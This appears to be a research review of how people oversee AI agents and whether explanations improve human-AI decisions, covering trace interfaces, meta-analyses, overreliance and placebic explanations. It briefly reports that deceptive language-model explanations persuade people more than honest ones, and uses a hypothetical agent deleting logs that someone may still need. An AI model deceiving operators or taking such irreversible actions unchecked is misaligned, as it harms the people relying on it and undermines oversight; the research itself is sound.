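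The effect sizes here are Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. Values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. People who found an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds against 271 (g = −0.65). Accuracy barely changed, from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18). People who missed an error were more confident in their wrong judgement with the new interface (g = 0.85).

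The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer correct outputs, two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The paper's figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display. The interface therefore slightly reduced underreliance but did not change overreliance.

The change in confidence may be a bigger problem than the missed errors. With the ordinary trace, people who wrongly approved an output rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for people who rightly approved one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7. An operator who feels unsure might look again or ask a colleague, but people using the new interface were about as confident in their wrong approvals as in their right ones.

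Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the highly visible green ticks contributed to this. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves. That may have hidden a real difference between the displays, because people who redo the task rely less on either display.

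With 12 participants, the study could not estimate these effects precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no gain, and the interval for accuracy runs from moderate harm to a large benefit. All participants worked for one firm, had used agents before and tested only one agent. The researchers prepared the highlights and checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones would contain some errors.

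### Interactive evidence

HANSEL lets people check and correct an agent's work on live web pages. After the agent finishes a task, HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages that the answer depends on, then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park by mistake. The user sees the wrong location highlighted in the search box and can correct it there without losing the student filter or the sorting by price. An ordinary link to the website would usually lose these settings.

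Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people from a university. Each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any they thought needed it. They used HANSEL for four answers and, for the other four, an ordinary interface that showed the agent's response with links to its sources. The agent's step-by-step trace was available in both cases. When people submitted a correct answer, they were significantly faster and reported less effort with HANSEL. With the ordinary interface, they often repeated the agent's work in their own browser, sometimes copying its steps from the trace. With HANSEL, they did half of the correct checks entirely inside the tool.

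The results for accuracy and confidence resemble those of the linked checklist. Each cell gives the ordinary interface first and the new one second:

| Measure | Linked checklist | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs handled correctly | 13 of 24 → 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 → 19 of 28 |
| Right outputs handled correctly | 22 of 24 → 24 of 24 | 25 of 28 → 27 of 28 |
| Average time | 233 → 221 seconds | 168 → 130 seconds (correct answers only) |
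| Average confidence out of 7 | 4.2 → 4.6 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because HANSEL's participants had to supply the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. But in both studies people became faster and more confident without a clear improvement in accuracy. HANSEL's two additional successes on wrong outputs could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. Live pages evidently do not prevent people from being reassured by a familiar process.

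Saving time is still useful, because operators may check more answers if each check takes two minutes, and may not check at all if they expect checking to take longer than the task itself. The experiments could not measure this effect because participants had to check every output.

HANSEL can also expose an answer that has no evidence behind it. An agent asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia answered from prior knowledge, without visiting a page for the information. A fluent summary could hide this, but HANSEL would have no evidence pages to display.

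The system's selection of pages can leave out useful evidence. It found 86 percent of the pages the researchers had labeled relevant, so it missed about one in seven. It also omits abandoned searches, which keeps the display short but can hide where the agent looked without success, something participants in the other studies wanted to see. Live pages suit questions whose answers are still on the web, but an operator cannot reopen a deleted log folder to see what was in it.

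### Checks during the run

Operators need to find some errors before the agent finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi report that developers supervise agents before, during and after the work. ReUseIt is designed to make checking during a run less tiring by replacing long recordings with tests of a few important moments.

The system has an agent attempt a task and several variations of it, five times each. It turns the failures into conditions that must hold before or after an action, and the successes into instructions for recovering. For example, web agents had selected a return flight for someone who wanted a one-way ticket, and increased the number of children instead of adults. A suitable condition would be that the form shows the right ticket type and passengers before the agent clicks "search". When a condition applies, a language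 model checks a screenshot to see whether it holds. If it doesn't, the agent retries the step up to three times. If the step still fails, the agent tells the user where it failed, why, and which actions led to the failure.

Across 15 tasks, the success rate rose from 24.2 percent for an agent with only the task description to 70.1 percent with these workflows. A language model judged success, and it matched a human's verdict in 78 percent of the cases the researchers audited. Liu and colleagues also report that nine users completed tasks more successfully and gave less guidance with this approach than with two other methods. The approach best suits tasks that an agent repeats, because it learns which conditions matter from earlier failures. It is less suitable when an operator cannot allow repeated failures, as with deleting the payment records.

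People can also watch the agent and step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks themselves and supervised the agent Operator through eight others, on websites designed to manipulate users. Letting the playback continue counted as approval and skipping as disagreement. Liu and colleagues summarise the study as evidence that human oversight can help reduce errors on such websites. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a less encouraging comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than whether they could correct them.

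### What would reverse the decision

The displays tested so far mostly help people check whether an agent did its work properly. They help less with judging a choice that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which folder to delete. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that for every consequential choice, an agent should state what would have changed its decision, in a form that someone else can test.

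The condition makes sense only alongside the decision it belongs to, so Lumbroso recommends a record with five parts. For the disk-space agent, it could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Options | Delete the logs, delete the installers, or compress the logs |
| Recommendation | Delete the logs |
| Rationale | They are the largest folder, and deleting them frees enough space in one step |
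| Confidence | Medium, because I did not check whether anyone uses them |
| Reversal condition | If any team still needs the logs, I would compress them instead |

The last line is a counterfactual explanation. It is useful because it identifies the fact the operator needs to check, which would take one call to the billing team. An assumption such as "nobody needs the logs" points to the same fact, but the operator can't tell from it whether the agent would have acted differently had it known. Lumbroso also recommends that every completion report name what the agent did not verify, which would give an operator some of what participants liked about the specification.

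An agent can invent a reversal condition as easily as any other reason. Lumbroso accepts this but argues that an invented condition can at least be tested and found false. In the proposed test, someone who was not involved first reads the record and predicts whether a particular change to the task would change the agent's choice. Then the same model receives the original task and the changed version, but not its earlier record. In the example, the changed task would mention that the billing team uses the logs. If the agent deletes them anyway, the condition it stated may not really affect its choice. The tester should also try a change that ought to make no difference, such as renaming the server. If that alters the choice, the agent may have acted for a reason missing from the record, or its behaviour may just be unstable.

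This amounts to a test of simulatability. Passing would not prove that the record describes how the agent originally made its decision. Two runs of the same model can differ by chance, so a fair test needs several runs of each version. The test is too slow for an operator to use on every action and would work better as an occasional audit.

Nobody has yet shown that such records improve oversight. Lumbroso's paper argues for the idea with examples from the author's own projects and does not report a trial of the test. It does report an audit of ten reversal conditions written during real work, all of which described the consequences of being wrong instead of the circumstances that would change the decision. For the disk-space agent, the equivalent would be "if this is a mistake, restoring the logs will take an hour". An operator may want to know that, but can't use it to find out whether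 deleting the logs was a mistake.

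## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Nobody has tested Lumbroso's records, but researchers have tested simpler explanations in dozens of experiments, and several teams have pooled the results. In most of these experiments, an AI gives advice about a case, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and a person makes the final decision. People do considerably better with explained advice than with no advice. Most of the improvement comes from the advice itself, because people who get the same advice without an explanation do almost as well.

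### Three comparisons

The claim that explanations help can rest on three comparisons. Suppose operators have to decide which of 100 folders are safe to delete, and an AI makes a recommendation for each. The scores below are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Operators without advice | 60 |
| Operators with advice | 70 |
| Operators with explained advice | 71 |
| The AI alone | 75 |

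Operators made 11 more correct decisions with this AI's explained advice than with no advice. The same advice without explanations led to 10 more, so the explanations added one. The company selling the AI could still truthfully say that its explained advice produced all 11. There would have been four fewer mistakes if nobody had been able to overrule the AI.

Human augmentation means that people do better with an AI than without it. Human-AI synergy, which is harder to achieve, means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that when an AI is more accurate than people, people can beat their unaided score by accepting everything it recommends. An operator who did this would show augmentation but would be useless as a check on the AI.

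Someone deciding whether to add explanations to a system that already gives advice needs to know whether people make better decisions with explained advice than with unexplained advice. If the question is whether to have an operator at all, they need to know about synergy, meaning whether the operator and the system together outperform either one alone.

### What an effect size means

Experiments differ in their tasks and scoring, so a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) first converts each result to a common scale. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference:

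SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The effect size is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. In an experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people predicted whether someone had a high income. They were right 73 percent of the time when the AI explained its advice with rules and 70 percent when it gave advice without an explanation. The standard deviation was 10.6 percentage points, so the effect size was 3 ÷ 10.6, or 0.28. Hedges' g, which the studies of agent traces also used, is this effect size with a correction for small samples.

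An effect size also corresponds to a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.52 would move the same person to about the 70th.

### Explained and unexplained advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options. The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. The table shows the average effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

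| Explained advice compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Unexplained advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The two meta-analyses agree closely, but they are not independent because they share some articles. The additional studies mainly made the estimate for explanations more precise. With 7,706 participants, Haag could distinguish the effect from zero, while Schemmer and colleagues could not. The effect is still small. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation was mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

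Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for instance, whether the researchers reported how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations had an average effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure is not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is not quite significant (p = 0.06).

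The benefit of the advice itself looks more reliable. When Haag compared explained advice with no advice, the low-risk studies found a larger effect than the studies with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), although the difference was not significant.

An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. A confidence interval can't distinguish between these possibilities because it describes only the uncertainty about the average. Schemmer and colleagues therefore also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which they would expect another study's true effect to lie. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74. An effect at the bottom of this range would move a median performer down to about the 28th percentile, and one at the top would move them up to the 77th. Alufaisan and colleagues found effects in both directions with the same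 kind of explanation. Rules seemed to help people predict incomes, but people shown rules made worse decisions when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend (−0.55).

Haag's larger sample suggests that such large effects are unusual. Chance could not explain about half of the variation among its 68 comparisons. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15 percent, while the average effect stayed at about 0.10. So explanations made little difference either way in most of these experiments.

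### Types of explanation

Haag also compared each of three types of explanation with unexplained advice: feature attribution (which includes LIME, SHAP and saliency maps), examples of similar cases, and counterfactuals.

| Type | Effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

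Only feature attribution had a significant effect, but the differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.49), so this does not show that it is the best type. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include 0.11. There is too little evidence to conclude that counterfactuals are useless for decisions or that they are better than the other types.

Haag suspects that these categories are too broad, because an explanation that suits one task may not suit another. A counterfactual might help someone learning how a system works but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found that the best form of support depended on the task, and that explanations written by a language model worked best in logical reasoning.

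### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a reason why explanations often add so little. They treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could improve a decision. Suppose R is the best average score that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If a program computes the explanation from the case and the AI's prediction, then:

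R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

A perfect reasoner who already has the case and the prediction learns nothing from the explanation, because they could work out everything in it themselves. Real people can benefit if the explanation points out something in the case that they would have missed, so how much it can help depends on how much they miss without it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's judgements did not already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

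Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so at least some of the improvement probably did not come from the explanation's information about the AI. A study that compares an explanation only with no explanation would not reveal this.

The equation assumes that the person can see everything the explanation draws on, but an agent's operator seldom can. If the disk-space agent's explanation says that it never checked whether anyone uses the logs, even a perfect reasoner who had read only the agent's final report would learn something new. If true, explanations of an agent's actions could therefore be more useful than explanations of a prediction about a review that the person has just read.

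### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) mainly tests for synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either does alone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people, the AI, and the two together performed.

On average, people working with an AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did showing its confidence.

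The figure for augmentation may be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which the AI had helped people. They found no such signs for synergy.

It mattered much more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were more accurate alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks:

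| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule an AI. If so, as an AI becomes better than its operators at a task, they will find it harder to improve on its decisions, even if its explanations stay just as good.

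Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was negative when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and tended to be positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the average for creative tasks came from only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero. Accepting or rejecting an agent's action is a choice between fixed options, while writing a better plan with the agent is closer to creating something.

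Negative synergy is a poor reason to remove the operator, because accuracy usually counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. For example, if an operator wrongly blocks five harmless deletions but stops the one that would have destroyed the payment records, the system's accuracy falls, yet the company would probably still want to keep the operator.

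### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these averages are so low partly because participants had little chance to learn. They found that only ten of the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after they have decided.

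| Results included | Outcome feedback | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Synergy was clearly negative when people received explanations without feedback. When they received both, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero. Among the results with explanations, the data favoured models with an effect of feedback over models without one by a factor of 21. The results without explanations showed no sign that feedback mattered.

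A plausible reason for this pattern is that operators can use feedback to learn which explanations to distrust. Suppose an AI sometimes recommends deleting a folder because it is old, and is often wrong when it gives this reason. Operators who find out which recommendations were wrong can learn to distrust the reason. Without that feedback, they can judge the reason only by how it sounds, and it may seem sensible every time. Feedback without explanations would show them how often the AI fails, but would give them fewer clues about when it fails.

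But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The reanalysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these could have produced the difference. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four papers. Berger and colleagues also ran 12 models that accounted for other features of the experiments, and the effect had the same direction in all of them. This makes a simple confound less likely, but an unrecorded feature could still explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

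Three studies that published every participant's decisions in order provide some more direct evidence of learning. In these studies, people learned over time to go along with an AI that performed better than they did, but only if they had informative signals to learn from. Most studies report only an average over the whole session, which could hide such learning.

Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt, but many operators do not reliably receive such feedback. If nobody complains, the operator of the disk-space agent cannot tell a harmless deletion from one that nobody has noticed yet. The negative estimate for explanations without feedback is therefore probably more relevant to this operator.

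### Could participants have known the right answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise another objection in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI, such as overreliance. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition.

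Hullman and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary experiment. Participants see the details of a flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, then decide whether to book it. They lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down one that is on time. The experimenters tell them that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. The AI also displays a confidence figure, but the experimenters don't explain exactly what it measures.

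A participant who sees the AI predict a delay cannot tell whether to book the flight without knowing how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, 80 percent of its warnings are right, and the participant should decline the flight. If only 10 flights in 100 are delayed, the AI correctly warns about 8 of them but also wrongly warns about 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings are then right, so the participant should book the flight. Researchers who count every wrong warning that people follow as overreliance would be blaming participants for not knowing how often flights are delayed, which they were never told.

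The best possible decision can also be wrong. An operator who accepts an action that is 99 percent likely to be safe may be acting sensibly even if it turns out to be unsafe. Accepting an unsafe action still counts as overreliance, so some overreliance is unavoidable unless the operator checks everything.

Haag's 0.09 remains a fair estimate of what explanations did in those experiments, despite the objection. Hullman and colleagues accept that if researchers randomly assign people to two groups and one group does better, the difference in what the groups saw caused the improvement. The objection does weaken the conclusion that participants used the advice irrationally. It also leaves open whether explanations would help more if people knew how often the AI was wrong and the consequences of its mistakes.

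Real operators may lack this information too. The operator of the disk-space agent does not know what share of its deletions will cause trouble, but does have some experience of servers and a stake in the result. Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume that participants in an experiment have the same goals and beliefs as real operators.

### Agents, long tasks and learning

These averages describe work quite unlike supervising an agent. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 results in the synergy analysis came from laboratory or online experiments in which people had only one task to attend to. Half of the results involved 30 decisions or fewer, and 332 came from single-session experiments. An operator may supervise the same agent for months while doing other work.

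In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave advice and the person decided. Only two of the 370 results involved a system that would carry out its own solution unless the person vetoed it, which is closer to how many agents work. Participants also usually judged one answer at a time, and did not have to find a misread directory listing six steps back in a trace or decide whether to interrupt a half-finished task. The experiments with flowcharts, checklists and live web pages did involve agents, but each had only 12 to 14 participants, too few to make up for the lack of evidence on agents elsewhere.

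Haag's analysis covers only accuracy on classification tasks, so it cannot show whether explanations save time or make people overconfident. It also leaves out experiments in which people received explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with the next one. Operators often read an agent's explanation after the task, when it can no longer change the decision but can still correct their mental model.

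## Why do people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation, and what helps?

An explanation may persuade people to accept more of an AI's right advice and also more of its wrong advice. If these effects cancel out, the average effect on accuracy is near zero, but people catch fewer of the AI's errors, and catching errors is a large part of an operator's job.

### The arithmetic of reliance

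Suppose a person has two options, such as allowing an action or blocking it, and an AI recommends one of them. The person gets the right answer by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and b is the share of its wrong advice that the person accepts. A low a means underreliance, and a high b means overreliance.

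The figures below are invented, for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice accepted (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 percent | 50 percent | 82 percent |
| One that persuades | 97 percent | 80 percent | 82 percent |
| One that helps people tell right from wrong | 92 percent | 30 percent | 88 percent |

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong, and people accept 160 of those with the persuasive explanation, compared with 100 without it. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation made no difference.

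Overall accuracy hides this because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, so a one-point rise in a offsets a four-point rise in b. For an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, a one-point rise in a offsets a 19-point rise in b. The more accurate the AI, the more an explanation can increase overreliance without lowering overall accuracy.

One of the two mistakes may also do more damage than the other. If wrongly allowing an action does ten times as much damage as wrongly blocking one, the persuasive explanation in the table increases total damage by about half, while the last explanation in the table reduces it by almost 40 percent.

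### More convincing, right or wrong

In many early experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who could therefore raise their scores simply by agreeing with it more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

In the study, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some versions showed only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others added an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

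People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89 percent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82 percent for people working alone and 84 percent for the AI alone. When the AI also explained its answer, people judged 88 percent correctly. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

Bansal and colleagues found that, for beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. The researchers think this is because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. Participants learned the right answer after every case, so those who saw obvious mistakes had reason to become wary. In a sample of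 written comments, 30 percent of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 percent of those who answered LSAT questions.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers selected convincing phrases from the reviews by hand, and more participants found these useful than found the automatic highlights useful (53 versus 38 percent for beer reviews), but they made no significant difference to accuracy.

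These were crowd workers doing low-stakes tasks, and the AI was a language model from before the era of chatbots. A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in people with some training for the job. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses and paid them for accuracy. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

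Whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = 4.3p − 4.6(1 − p)

The result is positive if the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time. If it is right 80 percent of the time and the two effects stay the same, the students would gain about 2.5 points. A hospital that counts only correct diagnoses would therefore have a reason to add the explanations, even though they make the students worse at catching the AI's errors.

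Explanations written by language models seem to have the same effect on laypeople. In a study reported by DHInsights, a digital health publication, a wrong AI diagnosis lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by 21.1 percent when it came with such an explanation and by 14.6 percent when it didn't. A correct diagnosis with an explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than a correct diagnosis alone did.

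iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened ideas with an AI's help. Written reasons made them especially likely to follow the AI's advice to reject an idea, including when an expert panel thought the idea should advance. A company that reviewed only the accepted ideas would miss these mistakes.

A language model can also write reasons to support a false conclusion. In an experiment with 589 people, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. An operator therefore cannot treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the advice is right.

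### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether understanding how a system reaches its answers helps people notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The simplest version of the formula used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight features.

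People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped them, since it was more accurate than they were.

The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because its formula adds to the price for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms there are. This fault is easy to find in the formula, yet people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain it.

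Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their last experiment, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. These participants corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. This is good evidence that participants could recognise the error but had not noticed the feature that caused it.

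The participants were not property experts, and a formula is harder to read than a sentence about one decision. But an operator could make a similar mistake with an agent's reasoning. An operator who follows each step of the agent's calculation of how much space its deletions will free may not notice that one of the folders is called "payments".

### Reasons with no content

Some explanations may persuade people without giving them any information. Researchers call these placebic explanations. In the best-known example, a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed with no reason given, and 94 percent agreed when the researcher was "in a rush". But 93 percent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true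 of anyone who wants to use a photocopier.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. A second saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty. A third saw placebic ones, such as "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

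Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten people given real explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given placebic ones. Both of these groups also reported more trust in the app than the group without explanations.

The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance. The placebic explanation was also not completely empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would bring "the best result". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the supposed reason did. The salad was also not clearly wrong, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would affect her diet too much.

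Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several studies of placebic explanations. In one, the explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI, and in another they led to misplaced trust. In a third, they increased trust only if people thought the explanation came from a human.

Bad explanations can also make people trust or follow an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI made its prediction. Participants tended to go with their own intuition,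 and those given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI.

A placebic explanation is therefore not reliably persuasive. It may work when it sounds like an ordinary reason and nobody has cause to examine it, but it may fail when people can see that it is nonsense or already have an opinion. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) included this comparison when they tested written explanations of energy forecasts, using language models in place of human readers. Adding any text raised the models' confidence, whatever it contained, but the explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Because no people took part, the test is weak evidence about how people respond.

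### Three routes to trust

Lee and See's 2004 model of trust helps explain these results. According to the National Academies committee, it describes three ways people come to trust a system, and explanations can affect all of them.

- Affective trust comes from feeling. People tend to trust what makes them feel good or safe, so a polite and confident explanation may reassure them.
- Analogic trust comes from a familiar pattern. Someone who talks like a pilot gains some of the trust that people give to pilots, whatever they actually say.
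- Analytic trust comes from understanding the reasoning behind a conclusion.

Suppose the disk-space agent writes, "In line with standard log rotation practice, I removed the archived logs." The calm tone reassures the operator, and the wording sounds like a competent administrator's. The explanation could sound just as good if someone still needed the logs and the deletion was a mistake. The operator would have to analyze the explanation to think of asking whether standard practice applies to payment records.

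Analysis takes time, and the committee warns that an AI's reasoning may be beyond what a typical user can follow. In the apartment experiments, the participants who saw the formula understood best how the model calculated prices, but this did not tell them whether the price was right for a particular apartment.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for some of these processes in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers altered some of the cars' data so that the AI was right only half of the time, and participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

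Over the 12 cases, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help only 0.6 times. The advice therefore left each participant with about 0.4 fewer correct answers, which is not surprising given that the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both of these views were linked to more wrong changes. When the analysis held these two views constant, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong changes. The link to more wrong changes was the stronger of the two.

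The link with responsibility matters for oversight, because operators may check less if they feel that the AI is responsible for the result. But the experiment does not establish that explanations made people follow wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem only slightly more transparent, and the correlation between receiving them and making wrong changes was 0.105, too weak to be statistically significant with 200 people. The researchers also did not assign anyone to trust the AI or to hold it responsible, so people may have judged it competent because they had often followed it, rather than the reverse.

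### Advice that people can verify

If most explanations persuade people without helping them find errors, a different kind of explanation may help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reasoned is not enough.

Suppose an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number because 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone with a calculator can verify this in seconds, even if the AI found the factors by luck. Such an explanation could not make a wrong answer look right to someone who did the multiplication. A description of the AI's method would not help most people decide whether the answer is true.

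Fok and Weld conclude that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's advice easy to verify, which limits what better explanations can achieve. For example, no explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend next year.

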